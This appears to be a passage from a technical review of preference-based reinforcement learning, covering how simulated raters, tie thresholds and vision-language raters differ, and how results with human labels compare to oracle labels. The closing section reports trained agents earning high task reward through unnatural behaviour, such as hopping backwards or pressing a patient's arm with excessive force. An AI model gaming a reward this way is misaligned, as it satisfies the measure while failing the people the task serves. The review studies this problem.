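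This explanation doesn't carry over directly to Skip. In discussing the result, Lee and colleagues describe Skip as dropping pairs with similar behaviour, but SimTeacher drops pairs in which both clips score low. It keeps a pair of good clips with similar scores and discards a pair of bad ones even if one is twice as good as the other. Perhaps the reward model learns little about good walking from comparisons between bad clips. Lee and colleagues didn't test either explanation. In any case, a result with the oracle isn't necessarily the best a method can achieve with labels from the same task reward.

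### The same β on different scales

Stoc has $\beta = 1$ on all four tasks in B-Pref. If the summed rewards of two segments differ by $\Delta$, the chance that Stoc picks the worse one is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

Only the absolute difference enters the formula, so the error rate depends on the units of the task reward and on the length of the clip. Take two segments whose sums differ by 1 per cent of the possible range:

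| Task and segment | Range of the sum | 1 per cent of it | Wrong labels at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, 50 steps, reward 0 to 1 | 0 to 50 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Meta-World, 10 steps, reward 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 | 1 | 27% |
| Meta-World, 25 steps, reward 0 to 10 | 0 to 250 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Meta-World, 50 steps, reward 0 to 10 | 0 to 500 | 5 | 0.7% |

The first and third rows use B-Pref's own settings. With these settings, Stoc is a much less reliable rater of walking than of button-pressing, so a larger drop in the walking score doesn't show that a method is less robust on that task. Lowering the error rate on walking to 8 per cent would require setting $\beta$ to 5. Under Meta-World's older reward functions, which gave about 1,200 per step at success on one task, a difference of 1 per cent would be hundreds of points, so Stoc would hardly ever err.

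Stoc's error rate also depends on how a method picks pairs. Stoc mislabels 10 per cent of pairs that differ by 2.2 points, which is the same rate Mistake has for every method, and it mislabels closer pairs more often. A method that picks pairs its reward model is uncertain about will often pick pairs closer than 2.2 points, so it will receive more wrong labels from Stoc than a method that picks pairs at random. Papers on the two methods would still report the same rater with the same $\beta$.

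### A tie threshold that follows the agent

Lee and colleagues did see a problem of scale with ties and skips. Because task rewards differ in size, they found it hard to set one fixed threshold for all tasks, and they tied the threshold to the agent's performance instead:

$$\delta = \frac{H}{T} \, R_{\text{avg}} \, \epsilon_{\text{adapt}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current agent's average return, and $\epsilon_{\text{adapt}}$ is 0.1 in all the paper's experiments. The product of the first two factors is the total reward of an average clip by the current agent, so the threshold is a tenth of that.

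On the Control Suite, with 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is 1 when the agent's average return is 200 and 4.5 when it reaches 900. Given two clips with sums of 30 and 33, Equal prefers the second while the agent is weak but calls the pair a tie once the agent is strong. Skip keeps a pair with sums of 2 and 4 at the lower threshold and discards it at the higher one.

A rater might plausibly expect more as the agent improves, at least when deciding what to skip. It is less obvious that watching a lot of good walking should make someone worse at telling two good walks apart. Methods are hard to compare with this rater because it responds to each method's own progress. If one agent has reached a return of 800 and another 400 after the same number of steps, their thresholds are 4 and 2. Where ties help, as they did on the four-legged robot, this could widen the leading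 agent's advantage.

### Two other ways to treat close pairs

Driss and colleagues write that their rater follows Equal, but they changed both parts of it. When two clips are close, their rater picks one at random instead of recording a tie. Two clips with summed rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ count as close if

$$|R_1 - R_2| < \epsilon \cdot \max(R_1, R_2)$$

so the threshold depends on the better clip in the pair and not on the agent's average return.

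Coin flips and ties would have the same average effect on the loss if a rater labelled the same pair many times, but a method normally queries each pair only once. A tie then teaches the reward model that the two clips are about equally good, whereas a coin flip gives it a definite preference that is wrong half the time. The relative threshold also concentrates these errors on good clips. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, reward sums of 45 and 49 get a coin flip, while sums of 0.5 and 1 get a correct label.

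The two versions of Equal had opposite effects on the four-legged robot. In B-Pref, Equal led to better results than the oracle. In Driss and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE, QPA and the other baselines got worse as $\epsilon$ rose from 0 to 0.1.

The size of PB2's lead also depended on the rater. With the oracle, PB2 and QPA performed about equally well across the Control Suite tasks. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, PB2 reached a return of about 750 on Walker-walk, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. Driss and colleagues consider the settings with $\epsilon$ above zero more realistic and attribute the result to pairs that are easier to tell apart. That fits PB2's use of three agents. More of its pairs differ by enough to get a correct label, so it probably received fewer random labels than the other methods. Avoiding close pairs would help with a rater that errs only on those, but not with Mistake,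 which errs equally often on every pair.

The rule for clear pairs may also differ on Driss and colleagues' open-square task. They state in the main text that the rater prefers the clip with the higher task reward, but in the appendix it compares progress towards the goal. Over 50 steps, an agent that waits one unit from the goal has a total reward of −50 and makes no progress, while one that moves steadily from 14 units away to 10 has a total of about −600 and makes four units of progress. A rater that adds up rewards prefers the first clip, but one that measures progress prefers the second.

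Choi and colleagues worked offline, where no agent is improving while the rater answers, and used a fixed tie threshold of 12.5. Their segments had 25 steps, each with a reward from 0 to 10, so the threshold is 5 per cent of the possible range of total reward. They note that this equals B-Pref's threshold for an agent of medium performance, one that earns 5 per step. For an agent that earns the full 10 per step, B-Pref's formula gives 25. Choi and colleagues also tried 25, and on the task of pressing a button from above, LiRE then lost its lead over ordinary training on independent pairs with the same preference formula. LiRE learns from the order of many segments, and a rater who declares more ties gives less information about that order.

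For the pair with sums of 30 and 33, taken from 50-step clips on the Control Suite, these rules give the following labels:

| Rater | Label |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Second better |
| Stoc | Second better in 95% of cases |
| Mistake | Second better in 90% of cases |
| Equal in B-Pref, agent's return 200 | Second better |
| Equal in B-Pref, agent's return 900 | Tie |
| Driss and colleagues, ε = 0.05 | Second better |
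| Driss and colleagues, ε = 0.1 | Coin flip |
| Choi and colleagues, threshold rescaled to 5% of this range | Second better |

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Random errors do comparatively little harm. If a rater flips 30 per cent of its answers at random, each answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, and with enough labels the errors tend to cancel out. On the lever task, Choi and colleagues found that LiRE with 30 per cent of its labels corrupted succeeded more often than ordinary training with clean labels.

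A person's errors may follow a pattern, such as repeatedly choosing the robot that moves faster even when it is about to fall. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises this as noise that correlates with features of the behaviour shown. It defines several models of this noise and uses them to test current algorithms on tasks from the Control Suite and Meta-World. Existing denoising algorithms, which try to find wrong labels and correct or ignore them, had difficulty detecting these errors.

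Algorithms that catch random labelling errors may miss systematic ones. ROVED, for instance, flips labels to which its reward model assigns a very low probability. This can correct a stray error that contradicts hundreds of other labels. But suppose a rater gets 100 of 1,000 labels wrong, and all 100 favour a robot that leans forward. The reward model can learn that leaning forward is good and predict the wrong labels with confidence, so the filter doesn't flip them. It might even flip some of the correct labels that contradict the pattern.

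So a method that copes well with Mistake may still fail with a rater whose errors follow a pattern. Adding more raters won't necessarily solve the problem. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the worst case, pooling any number of raters still leaves an unavoidable loss proportional to their accumulated deviation from an ideal rater.

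### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and can answer questions about what a picture shows. It can serve as a rater without access to the task reward, so it can be used on tasks that have none. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* found in experiments that the errors in such models' advice follow a pattern resembling feature-dependent noise.

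RL-VLM-F prompts the model twice for each pair of images. The first prompt asks for a description of both images and any difference in how well they achieve the goal. The second includes that description and asks which image is better. If the model answers that it is unsure, the program drops the pair.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared this with other ways of asking, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the rater on three Meta-World tasks. One version asked a single question about each pair. The others showed the model three, four or five images at once and asked for a complete ranking, "even if differences are subtle". The same model can therefore decline to answer under RL-VLM-F's instructions but not under the ranking instructions.

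To train a reward model on a whole ranking, Katkuri and colleagues used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the images, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If image $k$ in the ranking has a learned reward of $\hat r_k$, the probability of the whole ranking of $K$ images is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp \hat r_k}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp \hat r_j}$$

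For three images with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model ranks them in that order with probability $0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$. The alternative is to split the ranking into its three pairs and train on each with the ordinary formula. Each run used either 728 pairs or 728 rankings. If every answer was valid, the 728 rankings of four images contained 4,368 pairs, so equal numbers of queries again meant unequal amounts of training data.

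Average success rates over five runs, in per cent, were as follows:

| Source of the reward | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F, pairs in two stages | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Pairs, one question | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| "Oracle" | 86 | 100 | 88 |

The differences between the four ways of asking are small compared with the variation between runs. The gap to the last row on the door and button tasks is much larger, but it is hard to interpret because Katkuri and colleagues don't define their oracle. The oracle could be a rater that compares images by their task reward, in which case the gap would measure how much the model's wrong answers reduce performance. It could also be an agent trained directly on the task reward, in which case the gap would include all the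 performance lost by learning from comparisons.

Even an oracle that answers queries would judge something different from what the vision-language model judges. In B-Pref, the oracle adds up rewards over a clip of 25 or 50 steps, including any reward for getting the arm into position. The model is given a still image, so it cannot judge speed, and it follows written instructions about what to look for. On the button task, Katkuri and colleagues told it to judge how much of the button's shaft was still visible and to consider the robot's fingertip position only if the shafts looked equally long. On the door task, they told it to judge the door's angle and ignore the gripper. These instructions come close to a reward function in words, and preference-based learning is supposed to avoid the need to write one by hand.

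The results also depend on the images and the model. Katkuri and colleagues made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view, chose a camera position for each task, and needed several trials to find tasks that worked. The models they tested struggled most with grasping. The agent never succeeded at a task in which the arm only has to reach a point when they used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a smaller open-weight model.

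## Do results with simulated raters hold for real people?

People and the oracle can disagree about many pairs of clips and still train equally good agents. Even when people train worse agents than the oracle does, the same method can perform best with both. Readers comparing published results mainly need to know whether methods rank in the same order with human labels as with oracle labels. Researchers have tested this much less often than they have compared the labels themselves or agents trained by a single method.

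### Fifty people for every pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared labels from people with labels from the oracle on three tasks for the Control Suite's two-legged walker: standing, walking and running. For each task, they trained separate agents on each kind of label and a reference agent on the task reward. Every agent trained for 500,000 steps. The preference-based agents received 1,000 labels in ten rounds of 100, the last at step 190,000.

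For the human labels, 50 people watched each pair of clips and read a short description of the task. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, but Metcalf and colleagues dropped pairs where it was "cannot tell". They sent out 200 pairs per round to be sure of getting 100 usable ones, and collected about 280,000 judgements from 2,033 people. Each result is an average over ten seeds, and they drew ten random sets of 100 labelled pairs from each round's pool to see how much the choice of pairs mattered.

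Before the first round, the agents had explored without any task-specific training, so the first 200 pairs were the same for all three tasks. The crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71 per cent of these pairs for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running.

Ties explain part of the mismatch. The oracle in this experiment calls a tie only if two clips have exactly the same summed reward, which never happened in the first round. The crowd did call ties, and each one counts as a disagreement, even if the two clips had almost the same summed reward.

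The agents' scores depend on when in training they are measured. The figures below are normalised returns, which are the agent's task reward as a share of the reference agent's reward at the same point in training.

| Stage | Rater | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of labels, then 20,000 steps | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, up to the last round | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
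| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, after the last round | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After a single round, the agents trained on human labels were ahead on all three tasks. (The 1.01 for running means only that the agent did as well as a reference agent that had also barely started, not that it ran well.) Metcalf and colleagues attribute the lead to the ties, which would fit the B-Pref result for the four-legged robot, where Equal did better than the oracle. But they inferred this from the kinds of labels each rater gave, and didn't train an agent on the crowd's labels with the ties removed.

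The evidence for the early lead is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because it comes from a separate experiment with one batch of pairs. In the full training runs, the two kinds of agent differed by no more than 0.02 on average until the last round of labels.

After that round, their scores diverged. On standing, the easiest task, the oracle's agents reached 0.96 while the crowd's stayed at 0.61. The gaps were smaller on walking (0.11) and running (0.07). Metcalf and colleagues think that people can no longer guide an agent once most clips look nearly right, so the reward model learns too little about the difference between good and excellent behavior.

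Yet people agreed with one another more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people had just lost the ability to tell the clips apart, their agreement would have fallen. Perhaps they had settled on a quality that the task reward doesn't measure. The agent that learned to "walk" from human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once, and it's unclear whether the task reward is a fair way to score such an agent.

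### Does agreement matter?

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people and the oracle don't need to agree closely to train similar agents. They cite running, which had the lowest agreement in the first round but also the smallest difference in return. However, this compares only three tasks at one point in training. Over the whole of training, standing had the lowest agreement, and agents trained by the crowd ended up furthest behind the oracle's on that task. Lower agreement didn't always mean a larger gap, since running had lower agreement than walking but a slightly smaller final gap.

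Perhaps labels on which many people agree are better labels. To test this, Metcalf and colleagues took the usable pairs from the first round and trained agents on the 100 with the highest agreement among raters, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
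| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the highest agreement produced worse agents on standing and much worse ones on walking, but made no clear difference on running. This is probably because people agree most readily on pairs with an obvious winner, and the reward model learns little from those. The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst agents on every task, so labels seem to carry less information when raters disagree. But filtering out the doubtful pairs, as many people would do by instinct when cleaning human data, would have reduced the walking agent's normalised return by about a third.

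Metcalf and colleagues consider simulated raters justified for developing methods and testing their components, but they warn that conclusions may not carry over to people at the end of training, the stage that most papers report. Both conclusions rest on an experiment with a single learning method, which measured how that method's score changes with the rater. Another method's score might drop more or less when people replace the oracle, and only an experiment with several methods can show whether their ranking would change.

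### Agreement outside the walker tasks

Other studies report very different rates of agreement. According to Yuan and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2023), who developed the Preference Transformer reward model, found high rates of disagreement between small batches of expert labels and simulated ones. *MENTOR* (2024), which presents a method for agents that break a task into subgoals, reports a disparity of only 10 to 20 per cent between human and simulated labels. Agents learned about equally fast from both kinds of label on two tasks, pushing an object with a robot arm and crossing four rooms. The paper concludes that simulated labels could substitute for human ones.

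A drone experiment gives the most detail about a single person. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a small drone in simulation to fly continuous vertical loops. Their handwritten reward pays for speed along a circle and subtracts points for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky commands. One person labelled 1,000 pairs of clips, each 1.25 seconds long, and Merk and colleagues compared the answers with those the reward would have given:

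| | Person prefers first | Person prefers second | Person calls a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prefers first | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward prefers second | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Without the ties, the simulated rater and the person agree on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7 per cent. Two raters who answered independently, but picked the first clip as often as these two did, would agree on about 50 per cent. So the reward predicted this person's choices only a little better than chance.

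The rater had also designed the reward, so misunderstanding the task can't explain the result. Merk and colleagues take the result as evidence that a handwritten reward misses qualities that people see, such as smoothness and timing. They also point out that the rater could not see everything the reward measures. Someone watching a drone sees its path but not how fast its commands are changing, and a loop looks different from another camera angle.

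The table doesn't separate disagreement caused by the reward from disagreement caused by a person who might answer differently on another day. To separate them, the same person would have to label the same pairs twice. The choice of pairs probably lowered the figure too. The program picked many of them because its reward models disagreed about them, and such pairs tend to be hard to judge. Almost any two raters will agree when one clip shows a clean loop and the other a crash.

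The percentages from different studies are hard to compare. The walker figures are for the majority of 50 people, count ties as disagreements and come from clips of flailing, whereas the drone figure is for one person, leaves out ties and comes from clips gathered throughout training. We can therefore conclude very little from the similarity between the walker's 58 per cent for running and the drone's 60.7 per cent.

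### What human labels do to the score

The earliest comparison gave mixed results. On most of Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, 700 human labels were as useful as between 350 and 700 labels from the simulated rater. On two of the tasks, an author did the rating because time was short.

The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned much better from people than from the oracle. Christiano and colleagues had asked the human raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, an instruction the oracle did not have. They think this helped as a form of *reward shaping*, which means rewarding intermediate steps that make the final goal easier to reach.

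Reward shaping by human raters can also make results worse. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined preferences with recordings of people playing, and compared human raters with an oracle. Results were similar in most games. Human raters gave better results only in Beamrider, probably because they shaped the reward unintentionally. They gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, which the paper attributes to raters trying to encourage useful steps and producing a reward model that rewarded the wrong thing. Wrong labels also did more harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

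Yuan and colleagues got the opposite result in Breakout. They hired about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning, collected 2,000 labelled pairs for each of five Atari games, and trained agents offline. Scores are averages over three runs, with one standard deviation:

| Game | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 78.2 ± 7.8 |
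| Breakout | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 | 79.9 ± 42.0 |
| Enduro | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 | 196.9 ± 4.9 |
| Pong | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| Q*bert | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 | 11,013 ± 1,656 |

The crowd labels gave a higher average than the simulated ones in every game, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice things a simple reward misses. But in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the lead is much smaller than the variation between runs. Breakout is the only game where the difference is too large to put down to chance, and it could have a simpler explanation. Many short clips may contain no points, and a program that adds up points can't choose between two such clips, while a person can still see whether the player is about to miss the ball.

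They also managed their crowd more carefully than most teams do. They showed workers five examples that they had labelled and explained, checked answers against a small set of expert labels, and threw out those that fell below an accuracy threshold. On a driving task in which a car turns left, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98 per cent. They also gave less influence to people whose judgement differed from the team's. Metcalf and colleagues reduced the effect of individual quirks by taking the majority answer of 50 people. A team that hires a handful of raters and uses every answer may well see larger losses.

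On three driving tasks, agents trained on the crowd's labels succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 63 per cent for scripted labels and 70 per cent for a handwritten reward with eight parts. Most of the difference between crowd and scripted labels came from the left turn, where the success rate was 70 per cent with the crowd's labels and 52 per cent with scripted ones.

An average over several tasks can also hide a large loss on one of them. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one offline method on seven datasets with both scripted and human labels. Kim and colleagues collected the human labels for locomotion, and four people without a robotics background supplied those for a robot arm. The average score is 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, and the two datasets with a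 walking robot account for all of the difference. On one of these two, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. On the five datasets without a walking robot, human labels changed the score by less than four points in either direction.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Human raters who never made a mistake could still disagree with the oracle, because they may judge clips by a different standard. The oracle adds up the reward collected during a clip, a sum called the *partial return*. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes both models and adds a third.

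Knox and colleagues' model uses the *advantage* of an action. Write $V^*(s)$ for the return the best possible policy would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return if the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows that policy. The advantage is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

It is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one, so it measures what a decision costs. The probability that a person prefers one clip to another has the same form as before, with the sum of advantages in place of the sum of rewards:

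$$P^*[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^*(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^*(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big) + \exp\big(\alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^*(s^2_t, a^2_t)\big)}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how reliably the rater picks the better clip, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. This is called the *regret* model because regret is how far decisions fall short of the best ones.

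The models can differ widely, as they do on the two clips from the open-square task. The oracle ranks the agent that waits near the goal (−50) above the one that moves towards it from further away (about −600).

For the regret model, assume that each action has a certain outcome and leave out discounting. The advantages over a clip then add up to

$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

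The waiting agent ends where it started, so the last two terms cancel and its total is −50. If the moving agent heads straight for the goal as fast as it can, every decision is optimal and its total is 0. Under the regret model, a person prefers the second clip almost every time. Both raters want the agent to reach the goal, and neither has made an error.

### Judging by what the agent can do

The regret model assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends, but Dandekar and colleagues doubt that people assume this. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for one who drifts. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the perfect policy in the formula with the policy the rater believes the agent will have after training.

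The first experiment used simulated raters in a small grid with a goal and a cliff. The agent had a fixed probability of slipping, which meant ignoring its policy and acting at random. The rater assumed a value for this probability, which could be wrong. When the agent never slipped, its average return was 7.92 with a rater who assumed this and 3.47 with a rater who assumed it slipped half the time. When it did slip half the time, it did best with the rater who assumed that rate, with an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed it never slipped. But an agent that slipped one time in ten did better with a rater who assumed it never slipped than with one who assumed the correct rate.

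Next, the team asked real people to each compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. The team removed participants who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, which left 46 people in each.

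People who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who saw the good driver did. The effect was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.015$), and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The crash video could also have made people more careful about driving in general, whatever they thought of this car. To address this, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out the other one.

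If beliefs do affect labels, human raters may label the same pair of movements differently depending on which method they have been watching. In an online experiment, someone who has spent an hour watching a clumsy robot might prefer a safe, slow movement, while someone who has watched a skilful robot might prefer a bolder one. The oracle gives the same label in both cases. None of these studies measured how much this affects comparisons between methods.

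Instructions influence labels too. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to train an agent that swings a pole up and balances it. In their instructions, they advised that a pole spinning rapidly in circles is usually worse than one that barely moves. A task reward given for every moment the pole points upwards would favour the spinning pole. A well-informed experimenter can therefore pass on knowledge about how to solve the task as well as describing the goal, as Christiano and colleagues did with the upright Ant.

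### Does the winner stay the same?

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested this directly for language models. It trained the same methods on simulated and on human preferences and found that they ranked in the same order either way. For control tasks, the evidence comes from smaller comparisons.

Muslimani and Taylor tested a method called SDP, which collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour, labels each step with the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on these before the first query. In simulation, they added SDP to PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net on nine tasks each. It significantly improved the final return or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never did significant harm.

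Muslimani and Taylor then recruited 16 people, each of whom rated clips for one run of PEBBLE and one run of PEBBLE with SDP. Seven people worked on a pendulum task with 40 queries per run, and 12 worked on a task with a pole attached to a moving cart, with 48 queries per run (three did both). PEBBLE with SDP did significantly better on both tasks, in final return or speed of learning, so the two methods ranked the same with people as with simulated raters. On the cart task, SDP also performed about as well with people as with a simulated rater. But Muslimani and Taylor chose tasks that an agent can learn from few labels, so the result is weak evidence about the late stage of training, where Metcalf and colleagues saw people fall behind.

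*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compares three offline methods. Its own method, DPPO, trains the policy on the preference labels without a reward model. The other two use the Preference Transformer to assign rewards and then train with IQL or CQL, two common algorithms for learning from recorded data. DPPO had the best average with both human and scripted labels. Switching from human to scripted labels changed the results of DPPO and the IQL version little, but the CQL version did significantly worse. From the scripted results alone, a reader would correctly pick DPPO as the best method but badly underestimate how well the CQL version performs with human labels.

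Yuan and colleagues' results allow a broader check. On datasets from D4RL, they trained IQL, CQL and a third algorithm, TD3BC, on rewards from two kinds of reward model: a plain neural network and a transformer, which weighs the steps of a clip in relation to one another. They did all of this with scripted labels and again with crowd labels. The scores below are averages over the tasks in each group, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert, and bold marks the better reward model:

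| Tasks | Algorithm | Scripted: plain | Scripted: transformer | Crowd: plain | Crowd: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | **73.7** | 69.9 | **73.3** | 69.1 |
| | CQL | 50.9 | **52.1** | 50.1 | **55.7** |
| | TD3BC | **74.8** | 63.3 | 51.9 | **71.8** |
| Mazes | IQL | **58.9** | 57.7 | 55.9 | **56.1** |
| | CQL | 29.3 | **45.6** | 37.1 | **50.1** |
| | TD3BC | **28.4** | 21.6 | 23.8 | **25.4** |
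| Robot hand | IQL | 53.5 | **55.4** | 49.3 | **54.1** |
| | CQL | **42.4** | 41.6 | 40.2 | **42.2** |
| | TD3BC | 2.6 | **5.4** | 1.8 | **5.6** |

The plain network wins five of the nine comparisons with scripted labels. With crowd labels, the transformer wins four of those five, and eight of the nine overall. Three of the four changes could easily be chance, since each result rests on three runs and the new winner leads by two points or less. In the fourth, on the locomotion tasks with TD3BC, the plain network leads by 11.5 points with scripted labels but trails by 19.9 with crowd labels. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer picks out key events in a clip, much as people do when they judge one. If so, an oracle that weighs every step equally will understate the value of such a model.

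The choice of algorithm depends less on the rater. In the mazes and with the robot hand, IQL beats CQL and CQL beats TD3BC with both simulated and human labels and with both reward models, and many of the gaps are 10 points or more. When all six combinations of algorithm and reward model are ranked under each kind of label, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated) is 0.94 for the robot hand and 0.89 for the mazes. It is only 0.37 for locomotion, where TD3BC with the plain network drops from first place to fifth.

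A large lead with simulated raters often holds with real people, but not always. A lead of a few points, which many papers on new methods report, is much less likely to hold.

All of these comparisons except Muslimani and Taylor's are offline, but most of the methods in the previous sections work online. Muslimani and Taylor also surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024, leaving out work on language models. In 22 of them, people other than the authors had rated behaviour. The other 23 include the papers that introduced PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF, Meta-Reward-Net and QPA. Researchers who do use human raters often test only their own method with them. With simulated labels, Merk and colleagues' drone method reached 88.4 per cent of the reference agent's return and an older method reached 55.2 per cent, but they collected human labels only for their own method.

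Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Foresight*, point out that an unsolved real-world problem has no simulated rater. In a study with 18 users, they compared how human and simulated raters chose between clips and how the resulting agents behaved. Studies of this size are practical because each person gives only a few dozen labels. Ranking five online methods on a single task, with ten runs each and 1,000 human labels per run, would take 50,000 labels, or about 56 hours of rating at four seconds per query.

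## What does a score against a known reward measure?

In the standard experiment, the experimenters use the task reward to choose the preferred clip in each comparison, and then to score the trained agent. A high score therefore shows that the method recovered, from comparisons, a function the experimenters already had. They usually also train an agent directly on that function, as a reference.

Researchers accept this circularity for good reasons. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues state that human raters would be ideal, but that nobody can measure how well an agent satisfies a person's reward function, because nobody has access to it. With a simulated rater, the reward function is known. Simulated raters are also fast and free, and they give two laboratories the same label for the same pair of clips.

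Recovering a known reward from preference labels is a nontrivial test. If ties are ruled out, 1,000 labels carry at most 1,000 bits of information, and from these the reward model must estimate a value for every situation the agent may reach. The test lets researchers check a method where the right answer is known before using it where the answer is unknown, but the value of this check depends on how much the test resembles the intended use.

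Tasks with a known reward may not resemble those where people must judge the behavior, because they are a selected group. Someone has already written the goal as a sum of numbers computed from sensor readings, which is also the form that the reward model assumes. The function has usually been tuned as well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* points out that the true measure of a task is often *sparse*, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and that agents find such rewards hard to learn from. Experts therefore replace it with a *dense* reward, which gives feedback throughout the task, and adjust this by trial and error until agents learn faster. Lee and colleagues chose dense rewards for B-Pref because sparse ones bring separate problems of exploration. The hidden function in these experiments is therefore one that agents are known to learn from, which may not be true of a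 person's idea of a good backflip.

A score can support a claim such as "with 1,000 error-free labels, this method recovers the walking reward better than that one". It can't show that people would supply such labels, or that the method would work for a goal nobody can write down. A low score is somewhat more informative, since a method that fails with an oracle has failed under favourable conditions. It still isn't conclusive, because Christiano and colleagues' four-legged robot learned much better from people than from the oracle.

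On Meta-World, the score is partly separate from the reward that produces the labels. Lee and colleagues generate labels from the dense reward but report how often the arm succeeds. An agent can collect much of the dense reward for reaching and gripping without finishing the task, so a low success rate may reflect a flaw in the reward rather than in the method that recovered it.

Recent work keeps to the same design, sometimes by adding a step. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) tests a method that asks for preferences between imagined trajectories, which never took place in the environment. The task reward isn't defined for these trajectories, so the experiment fits a second reward function that ranks them as closely as possible to the order the task reward implies, and uses it to generate the labels.

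### Good scores for bad behaviour

The task reward can also be a poor measure of how well an agent does the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them after seeing the results. The agents train on these functions, but their score comes from the benchmark's own reward function, as in preference experiments. Two authors also watched recordings of the trained agents and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done so naturally.

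On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a benchmark for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 per cent of the reward, but raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't just a result of how the agents were trained, researchers scripted two behaviours by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, which earned about as much. On a care task, an agent scored well at scratching a patient's itch, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

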